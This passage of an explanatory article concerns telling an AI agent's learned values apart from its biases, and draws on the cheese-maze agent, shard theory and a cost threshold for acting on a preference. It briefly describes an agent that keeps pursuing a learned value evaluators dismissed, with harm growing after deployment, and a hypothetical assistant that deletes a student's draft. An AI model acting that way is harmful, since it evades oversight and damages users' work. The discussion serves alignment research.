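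When three other language models played the game, the same classifiers identified only 59% to 64% of motivations and 11% to 22% of belief systems. One difference was that questions from Llama 3.3 70B averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model. The classifiers had evidently learned features specific to one model, so a method learned for inferring one agent's goals can't be assumed to work on another.

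### What counts as the agent's value?

All these methods assume that the agent has a stable goal to find. The researchers who studied the cheese-maze agent doubt that this is the best way to describe it. They think its decisions come from several learned influences, which they call shards, and that the strength of each shard depends on the context. On this view, the agent's stronger pursuit of cheese near the top-right corner is part of what it values. A single utility function could reproduce this behaviour, but they suspect it would need an odd mixture of distances.

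One reader of their work predicted that, as agents improve, treating them as plain cheese-seekers would become simpler and more accurate. The reader blamed the narrow training, and expected that an agent also trained with cheese in the bottom-right corner would nearly always find it. Turner replied that even an agent trained with cheese anywhere in a 15 by 15 region still sometimes went to the top right. He also argued that shards describe people and large language models better than a single fixed goal does, and offered to bet on it.

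In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the researchers put the effect of context into the reward, while the critic puts it into a planner that better training would improve. This agent's behaviour alone can't show which account is right, but retrained agents could provide evidence. The reader, who had proposed the DreamerV3 experiment, offered even odds that its agent would find the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. Turner said that would somewhat surprise him.

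Turner thinks search is very awkward for a deep convolutional network to represent, so the cheese agent's architecture may keep it from becoming a plain goal-seeker no matter how long it trains. If so, experiments with a more capable design could prove the critic right about other agents without showing that the researchers had misdescribed this one.

Another test, which needs no retraining, is to check whether an agent's priorities change as it moves through a maze. An agent with one fixed goal and ordinary discounting should keep the same priorities throughout, whereas competing influences could change strength along the way. The regressions on the cheese agent could not test this because they used only one square in each maze.

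### Which mistake costs more?

Mistaking a bias for a value can lead people, or AI systems, to serve a goal that does not exist. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An AI assistant that misread this planning error might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. When the agent being misread is a trained AI, the same mistake may just lead to an unnecessary round of retraining.

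If evaluators dismiss a learned value as an artefact, the agent will keep pursuing it. Shuffling the options will not stop the agent, which may find other ways to bring about the outcome it values when it gets the chance. The harm depends on what the outcome is and how capable the agent is, so it could remain small in tests and grow after deployment.

If q is the probability that a preference is a learned value, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed value, treating the preference as a value has the lower expected cost when

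q > F / (F + M)

For an agent that chooses soft drinks, missing a value and raising a false alarm may be about equally harmful, which puts the threshold at 50%. If missing a value would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and a developer should act on the preference even if it is probably a bias. A lever test is worth running first if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of running it.
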